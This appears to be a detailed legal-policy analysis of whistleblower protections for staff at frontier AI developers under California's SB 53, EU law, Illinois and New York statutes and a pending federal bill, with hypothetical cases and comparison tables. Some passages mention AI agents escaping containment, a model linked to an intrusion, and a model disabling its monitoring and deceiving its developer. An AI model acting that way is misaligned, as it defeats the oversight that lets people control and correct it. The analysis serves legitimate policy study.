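Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, to people who report infringements of the Act. The Directive protects reports made inside a company as well as reports to the authorities. Kodama and Chen say employees whose contracts fall under EU law can enforce this protection from August 2026, which would have been too late for anyone who reported OpenAI's agents in May, June or July. Their guide dates from January 2026, before the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Omnibus, so the August date needs checking against the amended Act.

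The AI Act's safety duties have a lower computing threshold than SB 53, but they apply to a new developer later. According to Kodama and Chen, they apply to a company that has used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A company building its first large model could come under California's law the day training starts, but under the EU's safety duties only when European customers get access.

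The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 87 protects people who report infringements of the Act, so an employee who warns about a model still in training may have no infringement to report, however dangerous the model is.

Some early reports could still qualify, because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur as well as those that have already happened. An engineer who reports during testing that her company is about to release a model in Europe without properly assessing its severe risks could argue that she was reporting a likely breach. Her argument would get stronger as the launch approached. It would be weak at the start of training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do or whether the company will sell it. Internal use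 is harder to classify, because staff who use a model for their everyday work are not obviously doing research, but the company hasn't put the model on the market either.

The argument is weakest for a model that the developer never intends to release, such as the internal research model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Even after August 2026, an employee in Paris who warned about such a model would struggle to say how she expected the developer to breach the AI Act. She might have to rely on another EU law that the Directive covers, such as data protection rules.

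The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of the gap. It sets out steps that a developer can take to comply with the AI Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In Measure 8.3, as Kodama and Chen quote it, signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The person therefore doesn't have to identify an infringement, and the promise has no stated exception for models still in development.

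The Code gives less protection to staff who report internally. Signatories must maintain channels for raising concerns and allow staff to challenge decisions about risk, but the explicit promise not to retaliate covers information that goes to the authorities. An employee might therefore get firmer protection by using the European AI Office's online whistleblower tool than by talking to her manager, even though most whistleblowers try their own company first.

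The Code also binds only companies that choose to sign it, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025, but Kodama and Chen expected the European Commission to start enforcing it only in August 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act regulates the same kind of developer as SB 53 but does not directly protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, notes that New York's "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely". According to Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year*, the act became law on 19 December and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force.

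The RAISE Act could still help staff indirectly. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish detailed safety frameworks, so employees will have more kinds of violations to report under general whistleblower law. New York's general law, like Illinois's, may also cover warnings of danger.

Illinois will protect AI staff specifically. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The staff protections start on that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish safety frameworks. Throughout 2027, Illinois employees will be able to report a catastrophic danger but not a breach of a safety framework, because the state won't yet require one.

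The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but differs in wording that affects when protection starts. It covers a developer that "initiates the training of" a frontier model but leaves out California's reference to the computing power a company intends to use. A company could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply to it until the training run has passed 10^26 operations. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers only to frontier models, so a warning about a smaller model would not count.

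In another respect, Illinois gives staff something to report earlier. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing a frontier model in the state. An employee who discovered that her company had started training without filing the statement could report a violation long before the model's release.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes these requirements as ways Illinois goes beyond California. Illinois may be weaker on remedies, because its Act creates no private right to sue. Under SB 53, an employee can ask a court to stop the retaliation while her case continues, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*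 notes that the Illinois law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, which may supply the missing remedy.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI staff throughout the United States, but it has no force until Congress passes it. Grassley introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version the same day. US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the House bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Legal 500 described the legislation as still pending on 5 November 2026. If it has not passed when a new Congress takes over in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

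The bill would start protecting people earlier than SB 53 does. According to Legal 500, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, and its definition of a violation includes breaches of federal law in developing AI as well as in using it. Legal 500 mentions no computing or revenue threshold, so an engineer at a start-up planning its first frontier model could qualify. Claimants would have six years to file.

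### Whether Congress could displace the state protections

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. In principle, the secrecy terms of a defence contract could therefore remove an employee's protection without any new act of Congress.

The FRONTIER Act is the bill most likely to preempt the state laws. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026 and then split into separate bills. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would have established whistleblower protections while preempting state laws on model development for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act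 as making developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, but doesn't mention protection for staff. Congress might therefore displace the state protections without replacing them.

Saxena describes the preemption as covering what a developer does before deployment, the period in which staff make early reports, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that the June draft would have spared state laws of "general applicability". California's § 1102.5 should therefore survive, since it applies to employers of every kind. SB 53's staff protections are more likely to be preempted because they bind only frontier developers, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety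 laws of California, New York and Illinois. California could reply that a ban on retaliation regulates employment rather than how a company builds a model. If a court struck down the rest of SB 53, its severability clause would help preserve the staff protections.

Even then, employees would have fewer violations to report, because the state safety rules would be gone. New federal rules could make up for this, since § 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. But they would not replace SB 53's protection for someone who reports a danger when no one has broken the law.

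As of December 2026, Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. The bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the package could be ready for a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. If it contained no staff protections, California's would probably survive as the stricter rule. Trahan's party takes control of both chambers in January, which should help her version.

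Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, a critic of the draft, writes that it would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He doesn't list whistleblower rules among the things states would lose, but the bill would abolish many of the duties that staff can now report companies for breaching. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the language that preempts state law.

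### One model at four stages

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, starts training its first frontier model in October 2026 and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations in total. It tests the model in December, gives it to its own staff in February 2027 and releases it in the United States and Europe in April. Its revenue was $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Larkfield has employees in San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Paris who test for catastrophic risks.

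At each stage, a tester in each office tells her manager that the model could give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. She has good reason to believe this but doesn't know of any law being broken. The table is based on the assumptions that the danger is serious enough to qualify, that the EU's August 2026 date still holds and that Congress passes no relevant law.

| Law, and the tester's office | Start of training, October 2026 | Testing, December 2026 | Internal use, February 2027 | One month after release, May 2027 |
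|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (San Francisco) | Bars retaliation | Bars retaliation | Bars retaliation and requires an anonymous channel | Same as in February |
| California § 1102.5 (San Francisco) | None unless she suspects a violation | None unless she suspects a violation | None unless she suspects a violation | Same, but release brings more rules that Larkfield could break |
| Illinois SB 315 (Chicago) | Not in force | Not in force | Bars retaliation and requires an anonymous channel | Same as in February |
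| RAISE Act (New York) | Not in force | Not in force | In force, with no staff protection | In force, with no staff protection |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 (Paris) | Probably none | Arguable if the planned release would breach the Act | Arguable on the same ground | Protects her if the danger points to a breach of the Act |
| EU Code of Practice (Paris) | A reporting channel, but the promise not to retaliate covers only reports to authorities | Same as in October | Same as in October | Same as in October |
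| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US offices) | None, still a bill | None, still a bill | None unless enacted | None unless enacted |

The San Francisco tester gains an anonymous channel between December and February because Larkfield's 2026 revenue makes it a large developer on 1 January. Her colleague in Chicago gains protection the same day, when the Illinois law takes effect, and neither change depends on what the model can do.

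The table leaves out the general whistleblower laws of Illinois and New York. These laws can cover reports of danger regardless of the model's size, so they might protect the testers in those states at every stage. California's general law, § 1102.5, does not cover reports of danger alone. If the San Francisco tester had raised her concern in September, while Larkfield was still planning its first frontier run, SB 53 would not yet have applied, and § 1102.5 would have required a suspected violation of law.

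## What can be reported before harm occurs, and by whom

A worker who reports a danger claims that people could get hurt. Unlike a worker who reports a violation, she isn't necessarily claiming that her employer has broken a rule.

Whether a law covers dangers or only violations matters most before release, when there may be a danger but no violation. Most whistleblower laws cover only violations. Under such a law, a tester who found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent would have little protection for reporting it, even if the law covered staff from the first day of training.

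Governor Newsom set up California's expert working group on frontier AI after he vetoed SB 1047, and the group published its final report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the group's warning that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy, and create a clear risk, without violating any existing law. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports, and pointed to "good faith" reporting of cybersecurity risks as an example.

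Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had worried that the group's draft seemed to confine the extra protection to reports of conduct that breaks company policy, which would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They asked the group to be clearer and recommended the standard for federal employees, who are protected if they reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The final report kept the reference to company policy.

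SB 53 protects two kinds of report. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, covers information that the developer has violated the Act, and information that its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The second category is close to the federal standard, but California also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, which excludes many of the dangers that staff might want to report.

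### Catastrophic risk

Section 1107, also on FindLaw, sets five conditions for a catastrophic risk, and all of them must hold:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material". The Act gives no minimum probability.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model.
3. The developer's activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
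4. The harm would arise from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

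Under the exclusion for public information, a company can answer a warning about biological weapons by saying that the model only repeated a textbook. A tester who wants to rely on the Act therefore needs some evidence that the model adds expertise unavailable in published sources. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the exclusion for federal activity. She points out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still did lasting harm to people's health.

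*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that a model might create a risk of hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. If it helped many unrelated people kill a few victims each, every incident might fall below the single-incident threshold, and an employee who foresaw all of them might have no catastrophic risk to report.

### Critical safety incidents

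AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full Act, contains two slightly different definitions of a "critical safety incident". One determines which employees may report a danger, because a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The other determines which events a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

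| Incident | Harm needed under the Labor Code, which defines covered employees | Harm needed under the Business and Professions Code, which defines what the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | The resulting harm | The resulting harm |
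| The developer loses control of a model | Death or injury | Death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the model's behaviour must show a materially greater catastrophic risk | None, on the same condition |

Luskin seems to misread the definition in criticising it for requiring dramatic harm before a concern is worth reporting. The definition describes the job of an employee, who can spend years managing the risk of an incident that never happens. Luskin's list of incidents also omits deception, which doesn't require anyone to get hurt.

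Of the incidents developers must report, deception by a model matters most before release. For example, a frontier model might disable its monitoring during ordinary internal work and hide what it had done. If this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it, and any employee in California can report the company for failing to do so. The Institute for Law & AI treats deception as the exception because companies usually have nothing to report for the other incidents until harm has occurred.

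OpenAI's runaway agents may have come close to this in May 2026, but an employee would have struggled to tell at the time whether the agents had deceived the company or only escaped through weak containment.

The Act protects a warning about a future critical safety incident only if the incident would also be catastrophic. If an employee warns that the company will lose control of a model and five people will die, and she is right, the company must report the deaths to the state. But her warning would not have been protected as a report of danger, because five deaths is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The institute argues that protecting such internal warnings could have helped to prevent incidents as well as record them.

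### Broken promises and misleading statements

An employee who can't show a catastrophic danger may still be able to report a violation. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which makes the company's own promises legal obligations.

Several of those promises concern the period before release. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews the risks before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. If a company promises to complete a safety review before its own engineers use a model widely, and then skips the review, it has violated SB 53 even if it never releases the model. Only the Attorney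 General can sue for the civil penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, so the state may learn of the violation from an employee's report.

Misleading public statements can also be violations. For example, a company might announce that its tests found no dangerous biological abilities when its testers had recorded several. The Act exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a company that honestly misread its results. The Institute for Law & AI says the Act for the first time lets employees correct a company's statements about its safety framework, although only by telling the authorities.

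This rule might not apply to the company in Bullock and Arnold's earlier example, which misrepresented tests showing that its model could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The ban covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that damage is well below the $1 billion threshold. The employee would have a better case if the company had also misrepresented how it followed its framework.

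Any employee in California can report these violations under section 1102.5, whatever her job, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. For example, a recruiter who sees an email about a skipped safety review is protected if she reports it. An employee's job affects her protection only if she wants to report a danger that doesn't involve a broken rule.

The company still decides most of what its framework promises, and it may amend the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework gives staff fewer violations to report, so the company has an incentive to keep it vague, which is a milder form of the incentive that worried Bullock and Arnold.

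Reports of violations also give the authorities something to enforce. According to the institute, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger when no one has broken the law. An employee who reports such a danger to the state may keep her job, but the state may not act on her report.

### Reasonable cause and good faith

SB 53 uses two standards of belief. To be protected from retaliation, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation or a qualifying danger. This is partly an objective test, so a court can ask whether the facts she had would have led a sensible person in her position to conclude the same. To use a large developer's anonymous channel, she only needs to believe this "in good faith", meaning honestly.

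An employee can be entitled to use the anonymous channel without being protected from retaliation for using it. For example, a safety researcher might read one odd transcript and become convinced that the model is concealing an ability to design nerve agents. Her honest belief allows her to use the channel, but her manager might recognise her writing style and dismiss her. If a court decides that one ambiguous transcript did not give her reasonable cause, she has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1. Section 1102.5 wouldn't help, because it requires reasonable cause as well as a violation.

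The Institute for Law & AI, which identified this gap, adds that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. It says the author is easier to find if only covered employees can use the channel.

Having two standards makes some sense, because a company can read an unfounded report in an afternoon, whereas an unfounded lawsuit may take years. But evidence is often weakest early in a model's development, and an anonymous channel is useful partly because it lets someone else check a suspicion that one employee can't confirm. Under SB 53, an employee who reports such a suspicion risks having a judge find it unreasonable.

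The researcher would have had a better chance under a standard that requires only good faith, like those in Illinois's general whistleblower law and federal railway law.

SB 53 doesn't require an employee to prove that a catastrophic risk exists, only that she had reasonable cause to think so. The institute considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with earlier California law, and the law's text supports that view. Luskin argues that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by making employees show that a risk is foreseeable and material. This complaint makes more sense as an objection to the definition of catastrophic risk, whose five conditions make reasonable cause harder to establish.

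An employee who meets the standard is in a fairly strong position. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the developer's decision to punish her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to the developer than the Labor Commissioner's fines of up to $10,000 per violation, which the institute doubts would deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

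### Whom the laws protect

The table compares California law with the EU's Whistleblower Directive and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still a bill. It assumes that each person has good grounds for reporting and reports to a recipient covered by the relevant law.

| Person | SB 53, for a catastrophic danger | § 1102.5, for a violation of law | EU Directive, for a breach of EU law | Federal bill, for a danger or a federal violation |
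|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other employee | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractor | No | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | Perhaps, but only against her own employer | Yes, if her employer is a contractor or supplier | Probably not against the developer |
| Former employee who reports after leaving | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

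The definition of a covered employee is ambiguous. The Institute for Law & AI says that, read broadly, it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The Act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broad reading, but an employee may not learn which reading applies until she has been dismissed and has sued.

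Contractors have a much weaker claim to protection, even though frontier developers commonly use them for safety testing. The Assembly committee acknowledged that removing contractors from the bill left red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and auditors without its whistleblower protections. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that protected both employees and contractors, but the final law protects neither. A contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a California court that she is really an employee, but that possibility is a weak basis for deciding to speak up.

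Staff at outside evaluators may want to report a company that isn't their employer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe researchers who test an unreleased model through an unpaid partnership with its developer. These researchers might discover that the developer has reported their results selectively, or set up a test to understate the model's abilities. On a plain reading, the federal bill would not protect them against the developer, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors.

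Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the law that protects employees of federal contractors, and to *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's contractors. Neither fits unpaid partnerships perfectly, but both rest on the idea that people who inspect a company's work may need protection from it even if it doesn't employ them. Even with such a rule, it could be hard to prove that a developer ended an evaluator's access because of a report rather than for an ordinary commercial reason.

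The EU Directive protects the widest group of people. Article 4 covers employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people working under the direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 has no such rule for relatives, and the institute thinks this could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

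### Which dangers the federal bill and the Directive cover

People can report much less under the Directive. A report must concern an actual or likely breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive covers, and a danger alone is not enough. The definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without being strictly unlawful. An employee might therefore be able to report a company for using a loophole in the AI Act's safety duties, but she would still have to identify a rule whose purpose the company is defeating.

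The federal bill covers more dangers than SB 53. The text from US Congress protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting one of three things:

- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

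The bill doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or a particular kind of attack. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe before a federal employee may report a "substantial and specific" danger. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them.

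The wording about an employer's failure to respond, which Gitau and colleagues call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law, could make it harder for employees to claim protection. An employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as evidence that she was not protected.

This would be a particular problem for early internal reports. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger within hours of discovering it, the company hasn't had time to respond, so there is no inadequate response yet. Read literally, the bill might protect her second warning better than her first. A court could avoid that result by finding that she reasonably believed the company's existing safeguards were an inadequate response, but Gitau and colleagues expect such questions to take years to settle and would delete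 the phrase.

They would also add violations of state AI laws. As drafted, the bill would not protect a researcher who reported only that her employer had broken SB 53, even though that law contains many of the safety rules for frontier developers in the United States.

### The case for a narrower law

Business groups thought SB 53 already protected too many kinds of reports. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that existing law deliberately ties protection to illegal conduct, so that everyone knows which reports qualify. They argued that researchers experiment in unfamiliar settings and can disagree widely about what is risky, so a "specific and substantial danger" would mean different things to different people. They also argued that one industry should not have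 its own whistleblower law.

The groups were right that the standard is hard to apply. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar complaint on behalf of employees, who may stay silent because they can't tell whether a danger qualifies. But a standard based on illegality can also be hard to apply, because the law on AI is often unclear. The existing statutes that the groups cited would not fill the gap either. One section of the Labor Code protects reports of unsafe working conditions, which have little to do with the harm a model could cause outside the workplace. The groups also said that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of substantial dangers to public health, but it deals with suspected fraud.

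A better argument for a narrow law is that it produces better-informed reports. The institute counts this as an advantage of SB 53, since people who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can probably judge a dangerous test result well. An engineer in another department might mistake a harmless result for a dangerous one, and her report could reveal sensitive information for no benefit.

The OpenAI incident suggests that this approach would miss some useful witnesses, because a narrow reading of "covered employee" could exclude some of the on-call staff and security engineers who handled the early evidence. The argument about sensitive information is also weak when someone reports to her own manager. California could have let every employee report a catastrophic danger internally and let only covered employees report externally, which would have addressed most of the concern about leaks.

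### Five cases

The following cases all take place before release at a large frontier developer in California. In each case, a person reports a concern to a manager with authority over her, and the company punishes her for it.

In the first case, a safety researcher fears that a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that would kill 49 people. The Institute for Law & AI uses this number to show how arbitrary the threshold is, but the Act also counts serious injuries, and such an attack would probably injure at least two more people, taking the total above 50. Nobody can forecast casualties that precisely, so someone with good grounds to expect 49 deaths would usually have good grounds to foresee more than 50. The researcher would probably be protected under the Act. A colleague who expected about ten casualties would not be, although the federal bill could protect both.

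A security engineer outside the safety team who warns that an intruder could copy the model's weights is probably a covered employee, because the Labor Code treats a theft that causes property loss as a critical safety incident. But her warning may not qualify, because the theft of weights isn't itself a catastrophic risk. She would need good grounds to think that the stolen model would do something on the Act's list, such as help a terrorist build a weapon, and cause enough harm. If the company had broken a security promise in its safety framework, she could report that violation instead. The federal bill would be much simpler for her, because it covers security lapses directly.

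If a freelance tester on a three-month contract finds that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, SB 53 doesn't protect her because she isn't an employee, even though the danger is of the kind the Act describes. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her either, even if she also discovers a violation. She could tell a covered employee, who would be protected for passing on the warning. The developer could still end her contract without breaking either law, whereas the federal bill would protect her.

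Another safety researcher finds that a criminal could direct the model, step by step, through a cyberattack on hospitals that would cause $2 billion in damage. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so this danger doesn't qualify, however large the damage. Expert help with a nerve agent would qualify, because the Act covers expert help with weapons whether or not a human directs the model. It is unclear whether the Act covers a cyberattack that the model plans and carries out after a single human instruction. The institute reads the Act as excluding any attack that a human directs. An employee could reply that one instruction isn't meaningful oversight, and more attacks will happen this way as models need less supervision.

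In the last case, a product manager learns that the company will skip a biological safety test that its framework requires before launch. She isn't a covered employee, so she has to rely on section 1102.5 and report a violation. But if the framework says only that the company will run the test before release, the company hasn't broken its promise until it releases the model. SB 53 protects covered employees who report that a developer "has violated" the Act, and section 1102.5 likewise refers to information that discloses a violation, so the company could argue that a report made the week before launch was premature.

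She would have a stronger case if the framework required the test at an earlier stage, such as before wide internal use, or if the company had already publicly claimed to have run it. The EU Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur, so a colleague in Paris could report the plan before the launch, provided skipping the test would also breach the AI Act.

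## How quickly a report must be answered when a release is near

Suppose the law protects a product manager who reports, a week before launch, that her company will skip a biological safety test. The company can't legally punish her, but it can still release the model before anyone has looked into her report.

A company answers a report in four steps: it acknowledges that the report arrived, investigates whether the reporter is right, tells her the result, and decides whether to act, for example by repairing a safeguard or postponing the release. A cautious company might postpone the release before investigating. When a release is near, the decision whether to act matters most, but the deadlines in laws and company policies mostly apply to messages to the reporter.

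### Monthly and quarterly duties in SB 53

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces SB 53's rules on response times. A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. Every month, it must update the person who reported on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

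The section sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation, and it does not require a company to delay a release while a report is open. The company could lawfully send a monthly update saying that the investigation is continuing and that it has done nothing yet. It must send updates only to people who report through the anonymous channel. A tester who warns her manager in person has the same protection from retaliation, but SB 53 doesn't entitle her to any update.

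The Institute for Law & AI values the monthly updates because an employee who finds the company's response inadequate can then take the matter outside the company, and the quarterly reports because they show the board what worries staff and how the channel is working. Both help in the long run, but if a release is two weeks away, it will probably happen before the first monthly update.

If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person but must still share it with the other officers and directors. If a tester accuses the chief executive of hiding test results, for example, the rest of the board should learn of it within the quarter. Read literally, the exception does not forbid the company from showing the report to the accused person. It also does not cover an accused manager below the rank of officer, such as the head of the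 launch team.

An employee could argue that a process is not "reasonable" if it takes a month to answer a warning about a release due next week. The Act doesn't define "reasonable", and the Institute for Law & AI considers this vagueness one of the Act's weaknesses.

A court can move faster, and its temporary orders against retaliation stay in force even if the company appeals. But the court can act only on a violation of the section, and releasing a model while a report is open is not a violation.

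SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a warning that a release will lead to an incident doesn't start either deadline, since most kinds of incident count only once someone has suffered harm.

Complaints about a release can also come too late to affect it. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had released the model the week before and could be fined millions of dollars for a violation. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

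### Seven days and three months in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets firmer deadlines in Article 9. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days of receiving it. It must also name an impartial person or department to follow up diligently, and give the reporter feedback within a "reasonable timeframe" of no more than three months from the acknowledgement. If the company never acknowledges the report, the three months run from the end of the seven-day period.

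The Directive defines feedback as information about the action the company has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for that action. A company can therefore give feedback on time without having finished its investigation. Following up can also mean closing the case.

These rules apply to companies with at least 50 workers. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. Because three months is an upper limit, a reporter could argue that a "reasonable" time is much shorter when a release is days away. Member states may set stricter rules.

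An employee in the EU can go straight to the authorities under Article 10 without waiting for her employer, although they too have up to three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Article 15 protects her if she goes public after the company or the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time. It also protects immediate public disclosure if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible. With a release ten days away, only the second ground is likely to help her, and she must still be reporting a breach of EU law. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

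### Response times that developers state

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies about deadlines in their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI and xAI answered that they had none. Google DeepMind appears to have chosen the most demanding option, which requires an acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90. It also lets staff go to the company's leadership and to outside bodies if the company misses a deadline. Google DeepMind's policy is not public, so outsiders can't check its answer against the text. Anthropic appears to have left the question blank.

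OpenAI has since added timelines for responding to reports. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took its present form on 12 January, says the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It also promises an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomes these timelines as an answer to its earlier complaint about "communication blackouts". AIWI doesn't mention that both timelines appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct.

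A report about AI safety follows a separate procedure that sets no timeline. OpenAI's Compliance team reviews the report with experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance may then close the matter or refer it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It tells the person who made the report when the review is over.

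Choosing the procedure can be difficult. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it classes an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who reports that a team skipped a required test may therefore get an answer within 30 days only if the team skipped it on purpose.

SB 53 applies regardless of OpenAI's policy. It requires the company to send monthly updates to a covered employee who uses the anonymous line to report a catastrophic danger. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not promise these updates or quarterly reports to directors in its policy, though it may provide both in practice.

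### A report made ten days before release

Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, plans to release its model on Thursday 22 April 2027. On Monday 12 April, its tester in San Francisco reports through the company's anonymous channel that the model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The same day, her colleague in Paris reports internally that Larkfield is about to release the model without properly assessing that risk. The colleague has good grounds to think this would breach the AI Act.

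The table gives the last day for each response. The first two rows assume that Larkfield counts SB 53's month from the day of the report, and that French law uses the Directive's maximum periods. Each of the other rows gives the dates as if Larkfield had adopted another company's timetable and counted from the day of the report. Those dates are company commitments, so missing one would not in itself break the law.

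| Timetable | Acknowledgement | First update or feedback | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, anonymous channel | No deadline | 12 May | No deadline |
| EU Directive | 19 April | 19 July | No deadline |
| OpenAI's policy, misconduct | 14 April | 12 May | No deadline |
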